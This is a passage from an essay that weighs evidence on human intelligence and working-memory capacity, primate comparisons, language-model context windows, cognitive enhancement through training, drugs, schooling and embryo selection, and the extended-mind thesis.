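Halford and colleagues had themselves described two ways round the limit. People can break a problem into parts and deal with them in turn, or they can merge several variables into one. Speed, for instance, is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables. Once a pupil treats speed as a single quantity, she can relate it to other things, such as a car's fuel use. But while she does so, she can't see how speed depends on distance and time. She has to separate them again to see that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the speed.

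The chemist could break up her problem by listing every combination of the four conditions and testing each in turn. If each condition is either present or absent, there are only sixteen combinations, so she could track them in a notebook and would need very little working memory. With thirty conditions, there would be more than a billion combinations, too many to test, so she would first have to guess which conditions belong together. A larger working memory might well help her guess.

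### What it takes to see ABAB

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that a small increase in capacity can have a large effect because some patterns exist only across several items. Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB, in which the pair AB repeats. A learner whose memory holds three items can never hold the whole repetition at once, so the best it can do is memorise what it sees. By their argument, a learner that can hold four items can find a rule that it could not have found with three.

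They support the argument with a computer model that looks for short programs to describe sequences. It can describe "abbabbabb" as "abb, three times", and a learner that finds this description can continue the sequence. A very short sequence generally has no program shorter than itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. The model began to find useful rules once it could hold more than four or five items. The threshold presumably depends on which operations the model starts with, just as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

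The ABAB example is weaker than it looks, because an animal that can hold only three items could still learn to predict the sequence. As it watches a long run of ABABAB, it sees ABA, then BAB, then ABA again, and the third item always matches the first. If it learns this, it can predict every later item. An animal that has already learned that B follows A and A follows B needs to remember only the latest item to check whether the pattern continues.

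Chunking can also remove the need for a fourth place in working memory. If A and B keep occurring together, an animal may come to treat AB as a unit, and ABAB is then the same unit twice. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reports that other primates readily pick out items that often occur together in a continuous stream. But this kind of learning takes many repetitions, while a learner with room for four items can see the whole pattern the first time it appears.

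Other patterns are harder to recognise without more memory. One example is a row of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AAABBB. To check it, a learner has to know how many As there were, and rules about neighbouring letters don't provide that. A counter would be enough, but it would need room for larger numbers as the rows got longer. More than sixty years ago, computer scientists proved that a machine whose memory doesn't grow with its input can recognise only a simple class of patterns, called regular. This class includes endless repetition of AB but not matching rows of As and Bs.

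Some sentences make similar demands. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy and the boy slept. The reader has to keep three nouns in mind and match them to the verbs in reverse order. Most people find this very hard, though they easily understand "the girl the man saw slept". They know the rule but can't hold enough in mind to apply it to the longer sentence, which many could work out on paper.

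Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem that computers with more memory, relative to the length of the input, can solve more problems. This fits the physicist David Deutsch's view that a mind's only hardware limits are memory and speed. But the theorem concerns all the memory a machine can use to work on a problem. Besides working memory, an animal has long-term memory and a chemist has paper, so the theorem doesn't show that a fourth place in working memory is decisive.

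### Whether people simply have more capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi use their argument to explain how people came to differ from other animals. They think a general increase in capacity was enough, whereas many theories credit one special ability, such as grammar or insight into other minds. Capacity here means how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time, which includes speed and long-term memory as well as working memory. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that people differ from other primates in degree, but adds that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

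If this is right, other primates should have some success at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and people should do better even at very simple ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected many studies that fit both predictions. In one, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by imitation to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only human children managed three. People also had a clear advantage in tests of basic learning and memory.

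| Task | People | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd one out of three objects (90% correct) | 203 trials at age 3–5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials; monkeys: 3,508 |
| Learning to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | 30 trials | Macaques: 400 trials |
| Reproducing a series of locations better than chance | Up to six locations | Baboons: three or four |
| Keeping track of cards in a game of matching pairs | 12 cards | Chimpanzees and macaques: fewer than four |

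In another study, researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of language from an early age and compared them when both were two. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. But he struggled with requests that named two objects, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he was limited mainly by how many things he could represent at once.

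They give a similar account of how children develop. On a scale like Halford's, they estimate that children can handle relations of one variable at about age one, two variables at two, three at five and four at eleven. In children aged three to five, the ability to handle complex relations accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related differences in understanding that somebody else can have a false belief. But elsewhere in the article, they suggest that children begin to relate four items between the ages of three and five. This large discrepancy suggests that the count depends heavily on how researchers describe a task.

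Comparisons between species also depend on training. In a 2007 experiment, a young chimpanzee that had practised a great deal did better than university students in a test of memory for locations. Laland and Seed report that when other researchers gave students equivalent training, the students did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

There is strong evidence that people learn faster and remember more than other primates. It is much harder to show that these advantages produced all the other differences between them, because people also have language, long childhoods and a different social life. Researchers can't give a macaque a human working memory and leave the rest of the animal unchanged.

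Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could judge, for example, that two identical cups match two identical shoes better than they match a cup and a shoe. Untrained chimpanzees usually fail such problems, which are about relations between relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi count learning the tokens as an increase in capacity, because a symbol takes up less room than the relation it stands for. But the training didn't give the chimpanzees larger brains. They seem to have learned a useful chunk, much as the chemist did when she learned what "sulphur poisoning" means.

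### Social abilities and accumulated culture

In *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, MacLean (2016) gives more credit to social abilities. Humanity's greatest achievements depended on knowledge that people had passed on for thousands of years, so the first thing to explain is why people share knowledge so readily. MacLean quotes two psychologists who think that a child who grew up alone on a desert island might, as an adult, have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes.

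In MacLean's view, people needed both to understand what others see and intend and to want to share things with them. Chimpanzees have some of this understanding, since they can work out what a rival has seen when they compete for food. But they tend to do badly when somebody points to hidden food, probably because they don't realise the person is trying to help. At about the age of one, children start pointing, often just to show somebody an interesting object.

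MacLean and others tested 36 species and found that those with larger brains had better self-control. This could reflect greater general capacity, but MacLean suggests that self-control may have made people less aggressive and so better at cooperating. Laland and Seed add that the study's two tests of self-control don't correlate with each other, so it is unclear what they measured.

The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises accumulated culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes his example of European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often couldn't find food or make suitable clothes where local people had lived for thousands of years. Henrich also cites studies of Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. He writes that "we stand on the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits" (quoted in *Socio-cultural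 brain reprogramming*, Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024).

Culture can also give people thoughts they would not otherwise have. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, studies across cultures have shown that concepts of exact numbers depend on tools such as number words, which not every society has. Researchers used to believe that all people had these concepts. Somebody who learns to count can think about exactly 37 objects without any increase in working memory.

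Laland and Seed doubt that any single ability explains human success. They think language, planning, tool use and social understanding strengthen one another as a child grows up. They consider it possible that people are vastly better at general thinking, but say comparisons between species have so far given little evidence of this. That is hard to reconcile with the large differences that Cantlon and Piantadosi report. Part of the disagreement is about what those differences measure. Laland and Seed warn that an animal may also do badly because of its eyesight, dexterity or motivation.

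Neither capacity nor culture is enough alone. The stranded explorers had human brains and were still helpless. The bonobo had human teachers from infancy but fell far behind the child. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others is demanding because the learner must keep up with someone else's pace. Henrich thinks human brains grew because people had so much cultural knowledge to store. The two views fit together fairly well, because greater capacity helped people learn from one another, and having more to learn made that capacity more useful.

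### Returns on larger brains

Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence of how much a mind gains from extra capacity. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while Laland and Seed say three times. He thinks the species differ mainly in how their brains work. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have reached human intelligence much sooner.

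But Yudkowsky also argues that brain size must have been valuable. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and more thinking brought little further benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He infers that better methods of thinking made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

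The argument gives good reason to think that larger brains helped our ancestors, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether they helped by enlarging working memory. Yudkowsky himself mentions several reasons for caution. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average without being superintelligent. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

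He also considers whether the gains from human intelligence could happen only once. If they came mostly from becoming able to pass knowledge on, a further increase in brainpower might bring much less. But people may be only slightly past the point where that became possible. Talking doesn't let us copy a complete skill from one brain to another, as machines might be able to.

### Context windows in language models

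A language model's context window resembles working memory in some ways. It contains the question, any documents the user supplies and the model's own notes. The model can otherwise use only what it learned in training, unless it has tools for looking things up. But the window is much larger than human working memory. Some models accept a million tokens, enough for several novels.

The comparison is misleading because a context window mainly stores text. It is like a desk covered with all the chemist's papers. She can look at any of them, but she can't necessarily relate them all at once. In Halford's terms, the size of the window measures how much a model can hold, and researchers need other experiments to measure how much it can use together.

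In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid a fact in texts of different lengths and asked models a question that shared almost no words with that fact. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of these questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7 per cent when it was 32,000 tokens long, a quarter of what its window could hold. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had on short texts.

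The models may have failed to find the fact. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They gave five models problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, and added irrelevant material. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the text grew. It fell even when the added material was only blank space, and when the researchers prevented the models from attending to it, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

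These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may lose less. Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They told the model to repeat the relevant facts before solving the problem, which turned a long task into a short one and improved GPT-4o's score on another test by up to 4 per cent. The chemist does something similar when she copies three important results onto a clean sheet of paper.

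Taking notes can make up for a small working memory only if the model can tell which facts are relevant. Suppose a model with a small window reads 500 laboratory reports one at a time and takes notes on each. Two catalysts failed after the same technician had cleaned the equipment, but the model didn't write down the technicians' names because they seemed unimportant. It can't discover the connection from its notes, however long it thinks about them. It could reread the reports, but only if something made it suspect the cleaning. A model that could hold all 500 reports would have both mentions of the technician available at once, although it might still fail to connect them.

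## Enhancing human brains: what the trials found

Researchers have tried to make people more intelligent with training, drugs and schooling, and companies now offer to select embryos for IQ. Nobody can enlarge a person's working memory the way an engineer enlarges a language model's context window, but these attempts provide some of the most direct evidence on whether improving one part of a human mind improves the rest.

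### How speed and working memory relate to g

In a typical reaction-time test, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears in one of several places, and researchers compare how quickly people respond. *Binet's Error* describes a 1970s theory that everybody's mind runs much the same program, but some people have a faster processor. Their extra speed would help them on every mental test, which would explain g. The main rival theory explains g by how well people control their thinking.

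Quick people tend to reason better, but the link is modest. *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia* gives a typical correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 between processing speed and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. At a correlation of 0.35, someone faster than 84 per cent of people would on average score about five IQ points above the mean. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, studied 2,196 Scots from three age groups and found that the strength of the link depends on age.

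Time limits alone could produce such a correlation, since quick people finish more questions. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023) found a correlation of 0.42 between fast reactions and high reasoning scores. The correlation fell to 0.32 when the researchers statistically separated out the effect of the time limit, so time pressure explained only part of it.

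Working memory is more closely linked to intelligence. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 86 samples that found an average correlation of 0.48. Another meta-analysis, which used only 14 data sets and accounted for measurement error, found 0.72, and a reanalysis found 0.85. Some psychologists concluded that reasoning is little more than working memory.

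But these are only correlations. Fast cars tend to have good brakes, because expensive models have both, but fitting better brakes doesn't make a car faster. Hagemann and colleagues point out that some studies used arithmetic problems to measure both working memory and reasoning, so people who were good at arithmetic did well on both. Motivated people may also try harder at every test. Good reasoning might even raise working memory scores, if people who reason well find cleverer ways to remember things.

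To test whether working memory has a causal effect on reasoning, Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students a hard reasoning test and a second task to do at the same time. Students who had to produce random numbers, which occupies the part of working memory that directs attention, solved fewer problems. Tasks that occupied only the storage of sounds or images made no difference. The second tasks accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores, but for about 40 per cent when other students did them during tests of working memory itself. This is good evidence that people need working memory to reason, and that reasoning also depends on other things. It is weaker evidence about enhancement, because adding working memory might not improve reasoning even though occupying it makes reasoning worse.

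### What would count as raising g

Someone who practises IQ puzzles will get better at them, and her measured IQ may rise while her g stays the same. No single test measures g, so researchers have to look at the pattern of gains across many tests, including some that are nothing like the training.

Suppose a treatment raises g by half a standard deviation. A test that correlates 0.8 with g should then rise by 0.4 standard deviations, and one that correlates 0.4 with g should rise by 0.2. If the first test doesn't change and the second rises by 0.6, the average gain is the same, but the treatment has probably taught something specific to the second test. Researchers can check whether a change in one common factor explains all the gains. They also need a comparison group that expects to improve just as much, and they should test people again after the treatment ends. Ideally, the treated group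 would also learn an unfamiliar job faster than the comparison group.

This standard may be too strict, because g comes from differences between people, and a treatment could improve thinking in general without following the same pattern. But a treatment that improves scores on only one kind of test has not raised g.

### Training working memory

Reasoning and working memory seem to have the same limits, which *Enhancing Intelligence* (2018) gives as the reason to expect that training memory would help reasoning. In the best-known exercise, the dual n-back, people watch a square move around a grid while hearing a series of letters. They respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from, say, two steps before. As they improve, the program increases the gap to three steps, then four.

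Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had people practise a working-memory task for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Afterwards the trained groups did better on a reasoning test than people who had not trained, and longer training brought larger gains. Training accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores. However, the comparison groups did nothing between the first and second reasoning tests, so they had no reason to expect to improve or to try harder the second time.

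Later trials gave the comparison groups a task. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, the comparison group did a version of the exercise that never got harder. The group doing the real version improved at it by 44 per cent in 20 days but did no better than the comparison group on reasoning or on a different memory test. In another trial, the comparison group practised searching for objects on a screen, and the scores of the group doing memory training fell on six of eight reasoning tests. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) reports that people who completed 20 sessions were still better at the exercise six months later but had not improved at anything else.

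Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the training "near transfer", and improvement on quite different tasks "far transfer". *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2013) pooled 23 studies and found near transfer but no convincing sign of far transfer. *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) repeated the analysis with 87 publications. The table shows roughly how much more the trained groups gained than comparison groups that had also done some activity, on a scale like IQ's.

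| What the researchers tested | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent on an IQ-type scale |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | 0.8 | 12 points |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 | 4 or 5 points |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | Less than 0.1 | Less than 1.5 points |

If the whole correlation between working memory and intelligence were causal, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory should have raised intelligence by roughly 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, or two to four IQ points. The actual gain in intelligence was smaller. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme also found that the studies with the largest memory gains did not have larger gains elsewhere. But training may have taught people better ways to group the items without giving them more capacity, in which case these trials don't show what a real increase in capacity would do.

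Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* describes two other meta-analyses that did find a small to medium improvement in fluid intelligence, one from n-back training in young and middle-aged adults and one from various kinds of training in old people. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme disputed both. More training doesn't seem to help. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* describes a two-year study in which scores on individual tests of learned knowledge changed by between −0.33 and +0.21 standard deviations, but the factor common to those tests did not change significantly.

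### Stimulant drugs

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three drugs that healthy people sometimes take to help them study or work: methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. For example, suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and the items are one of 6 kilograms worth $30 and two of 5 kilograms worth $24 and $23. The first item has the highest value per kilogram, but choosing it leaves no room for either of the others, which fit together and are worth $47. With more items, there are quickly too many combinations to check.

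On the drugs, people searched more but with worse judgement, in the terms used for chess programs. They spent longer on each problem and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but the knapsacks they ended up with were worth less. Their chance of finding the best combination, about one in two, did not fall significantly. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased effort but reduced its quality, partly because people moved items in and out more randomly.

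People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* reports that nicotine similarly helped the people who had done worst on a placebo and harmed those who had done best. Chance may explain some of this, because somebody who had an unusually good day on the placebo will probably do worse on any other day. But chance alone should bring good performers closer to the average, not below it.

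The effects also depend on the drug, the dose and the task. A meta-analysis cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found that methylphenidate improved memory somewhat but did not significantly improve attention or the control of thought. A stimulant may well help a tired chemist get more done that evening, but these trials show little sign of a general gain in ability.

### Schooling

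Education has a much better record. Pupils who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but this is partly because able pupils choose to stay. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore used only studies that try to separate this choice from the effect of schooling itself. It combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people.

| Whom the researchers compared | IQ points per extra year of education |
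|---|---|
| People with the same early test score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the school-leaving law | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway provided one of the best natural experiments on schooling and intelligence. Between 1955 and 1972, it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with some areas making the change earlier than others. Each extra year of school raised young men's scores on the army's intelligence test at 19 by about 3.7 points.

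Ritchie and Tucker-Drob advise caution about the largest figure, because they found no study that checked whether those gains lasted into adulthood. In that group of studies, an extra year of school added 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. The gains from changes in the law seem to last, with no clear decline in people as old as 71. Nobody knows whether the gains from successive years add up, so we can't multiply two points by twelve years of school.

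Even the smallest figure may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that the effect of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for errors in the early test. Suppose two children both score 100, but one had a bad day and would normally score 105. That child is more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test, so researchers who rely on the early scores will wrongly attribute the difference to university.

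Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether schooling raises g, because most of the studies they analysed reported separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had examined the question in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), using 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising g. This was only one group, and nobody had assigned its members to different amounts of schooling. But even if the finding holds generally, a person who reasons better about numbers, words and diagrams has gained a great deal.

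### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos, each with a different mixture of their genes. A company can read an embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on IQ. The total is called a polygenic score. If the couple choose the embryo with the highest score, its expected advantage over an average embryo of theirs is

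gain = 15 × r × √½ × m(n).

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- r is the correlation between the score and IQ in the population, so r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score accounts for.
- √½, about 0.71, appears because the scores of one couple's embryos have only half the variance of scores in the population.
- m(n) is how many standard deviations the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

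*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that accounted for 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, so r was about 0.21. The formula gives a gain of 2.6 points from five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and 3.4 from ten. When the researchers simulated embryos from real people's genomes, they got gains of about 2.5 and 3 points.

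Carl Shulman and Bostrom had published much higher figures in 2014, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*: 11.5 points from ten embryos and 18.8 from a hundred. They used the same statistics but assumed a far better score that accounted for half of the variation in IQ. They were estimating what selection might achieve once geneticists knew much more, so their figures don't contradict the later ones.

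The American company Nucleus Genomics now sells IQ predictions for embryos. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company calculates an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The highest-scoring embryo's advantage over an average one is half that, about 7.2 points. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation, and putting that figure into the formula gives almost exactly the same gain.

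The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues for a lower maximum gain from embryo selection. It uses a study of siblings in which common genetic variants accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. On that basis, choosing among ten embryos would gain only about six IQ points, even if the genetic score captured the effects of those variants perfectly. The post adds that a person's IQ score differs by eight points on average between two tests a month apart.

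| Score | Share of IQ variation | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Critic's upper limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Nucleus claims more than the critic thinks possible. The difference might come from how each side handles errors in the intelligence tests, since an unreliable test makes every genetic score look worse. A score based on unrelated people also partly reflects their upbringing, because some variants are more common in better-off families. Embryos of the same couple don't differ in this way. Nucleus addressed this problem by checking its score on about 40,000 siblings, but all of them had European ancestry.

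An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Even if the higher-scoring of two sibling embryos is predicted to come out seven points ahead of a random choice, the child will differ from that prediction. If Nucleus's figure is right and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the higher-scoring embryo would become the more intelligent adult in only about 64 per cent of pairs. Height is easier to predict than IQ, but Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of the 28 large families that Karavani and colleagues studied.

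In September 2026, a US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that there was too little evidence to offer patients any polygenic screening. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that the issue has divided scientists. All the IQ figures come from models, and nobody has followed selected children to adulthood to see whether they score higher, let alone whether they have more g.

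### Brain implants

Most existing brain implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Deep brain stimulators reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Since 2024, paralysed people with implants from the company Neuralink have moved a computer cursor by thinking about it. Also in 2024, researchers in California reported that a man who could no longer speak clearly had used an implant to produce about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth the speed of ordinary conversation.

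In a 2018 experiment that came closer to enhancement, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, in people with epilepsy. When they stimulated the hippocampus with patterns that had accompanied successful remembering, the patients did about a third better on a memory test. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the treatment might help healthy people much less.

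In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that healthy people would gain little from a faster link to a computer. Implant surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and a screen already offers most of the benefit. The eye sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the brain has a large visual system to interpret them. If an implant delivered a 300-page book to the chemist in a second, she would understand it no faster than before. Sending thoughts directly between brains would also be hard, because each brain stores ideas in its own way and the implant would have to translate.

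This is a strong argument against implants that only deliver information faster, but a weaker one against implants that add working memory or take over part of the thinking. Deaf people who receive a cochlear implant learn over months to understand signals that at first sound like noise, so a brain might also learn to use an artificial memory. Nobody has built such a device for healthy people, and it would have to work closely with the brain's own reasoning to be better than a notebook.

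### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why, if a proposed enhancement is such an improvement, people haven't already evolved it. Natural selection has had a very long time to adjust the brain, so a change that seems purely beneficial may have a hidden drawback. The two describe several kinds of answer that would leave room for enhancement.

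Conditions may have changed since our brains evolved. A brain that used more energy could have starved our ancestors in a bad winter, but many people today eat more than they need. Larger heads made birth more dangerous before doctors could perform caesareans. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what people want for themselves. A talent for chemistry would have done little to help someone raise children 50,000 years ago. And some improvements may not have evolved because they need several changes at once, each harmful without the others, or because there hasn't been enough time.

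Stimulants do badly on this test. A fairly simple mutation could presumably make the brain release more dopamine, the chemical messenger most of these drugs act on. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) explains that too little dopamine makes it hard to concentrate, while too much can make people impulsive and weaken their control over their thoughts. Evolution has probably produced a reasonable level in most people. A drug could still help people with unusually low levels, or people who have to stay awake for night shifts, which our ancestors never worked.

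Schooling can improve on what evolution gave us because genes can't contain algebra. Embryo selection plausibly can too, because slightly harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection removes them slowly. An embryo with fewer of them might be better off without any drawback. But a variant that raises IQ may also have unwanted effects, which may explain why other forms of the gene, rarer or more common, have persisted.

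Bostrom and Sandberg offer the question as a way to decide which treatments are worth testing in a trial. For a drug meant to improve memory, researchers would look for what the body loses in exchange, such as sleep, energy or the ability to forget. The question can't replace a trial, because people can easily invent a story about our ancestors that makes almost any treatment look promising.

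## Tools and the extended mind

Tools have improved what people achieve far more than training programmes or stimulants have. Nobody has built an implant that adds working memory, but a chemist can buy a notebook for a few pounds. Engelbart credited the gains from tools to the whole system of a person, her methods and her equipment, and thought that her native intelligence stayed the same. Some philosophers argue that a notebook can be part of her mind, and if they are right, the right tool could change the mind itself.

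### What paper does to a multiplication

Suppose the chemist has to multiply 347 by 286 in her head. She might work out 347 × 6 = 2,082, then 347 × 80 = 27,760, and add them to get 29,842. Then she adds 347 × 200 = 69,400 to get 99,242. Throughout, she has to remember both original numbers, the running total and how far she has got. Most people forget one of these and have to start again.

On paper, she has less to remember at any one time. She multiplies 7 by 6, writes down the 2 and carries the 4. Nine small products give her three rows of digits, which she adds column by column. She also has to write and read, so she may take more steps than before, but each one is easy. If her brain were ten times faster, she would finish the mental method in a tenth of the time, but she would still have to keep the same figures in mind.

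Notation also affects what she has to know. In our numerals, a digit's position shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds, so the times tables up to 9 × 9 are enough for numbers of any length. Roman and Egyptian numerals have no such columns. Egyptian scribes multiplied by doubling. Doubling 347 eight times gives 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times 347. Since 286 is 256 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, adding the five matching results gives 99,242 again.

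| Method | Steps | What she keeps in mind | What she must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her head | Three large products, two additions | Both numbers, the running total, her place | Times tables |
| Columns on paper | Nine small products, one addition | Two digits and a carry | Times tables up to 9 × 9 |
| Doubling on paper | Eight doublings, one addition | A digit and a carry | How to double and add |
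| Calculator | Typing and reading | Almost nothing | Which numbers to multiply |

Some tools let people look at something they would otherwise have to imagine. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that players take about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees, but about 0.3 seconds to choose and press the button that turns it on the screen. They found that players often turn a shape to see whether it fits before deciding where to put it.

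### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that rotating the shape on the screen is part of the player's thinking. They imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. We would count the implant's work as thinking, and the button does the same work outside the head. Their general rule, usually called the parity principle, is that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

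The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processes from a more contentious one about beliefs, which rests on two imaginary people. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

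1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind.
2. It counted as a belief because the information was ready to guide what she did.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook was ready to guide him in the same way.
4. Being inside or outside the skull does not, by itself, make a difference.
5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

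Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he finds there, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. Someone who looks up one address in a guidebook does not meet these conditions, and in 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of them for most people.

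One can object that somebody might steal the notebook, or that Otto can't read it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory also fails when she is drunk or asleep, and we don't say that her beliefs vanish. One can also object that Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga simply remembers. They reply that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of its eyes, and they think it would still be remembering.

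Premise 3 is harder to accept in full. Inga's memories connect with one another without effort. If she hears that 53rd Street is flooded, she may at once worry about the museum, but Otto won't unless he happens to look at the right page. Clark and Chalmers could reply that some people's memories are also badly connected, and they describe such a person, Lucy, who still has beliefs. But the connections matter a great deal for intelligence, since noticing them is much of what a good scientist does.

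Automatic trust in a tool can also lead people to accept false information. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had always been there. Clark and Chalmers had asked whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had put in his notebook, but they left the question open.

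### Connected to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle but are not part of it.

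"The Bounds of Cognition", by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, argues that we need to know what makes a process mental before we can decide whether a tool is part of a mind. It proposes that mental processes must involve "non-derived content", which is meaning that doesn't depend on anybody's agreement. The written word "dog" refers to dogs because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog needs no such convention. In Andy Clark and David Chalmers's thought experiment, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember things. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the ink in his notebook isn't a belief, because it means something only by convention.

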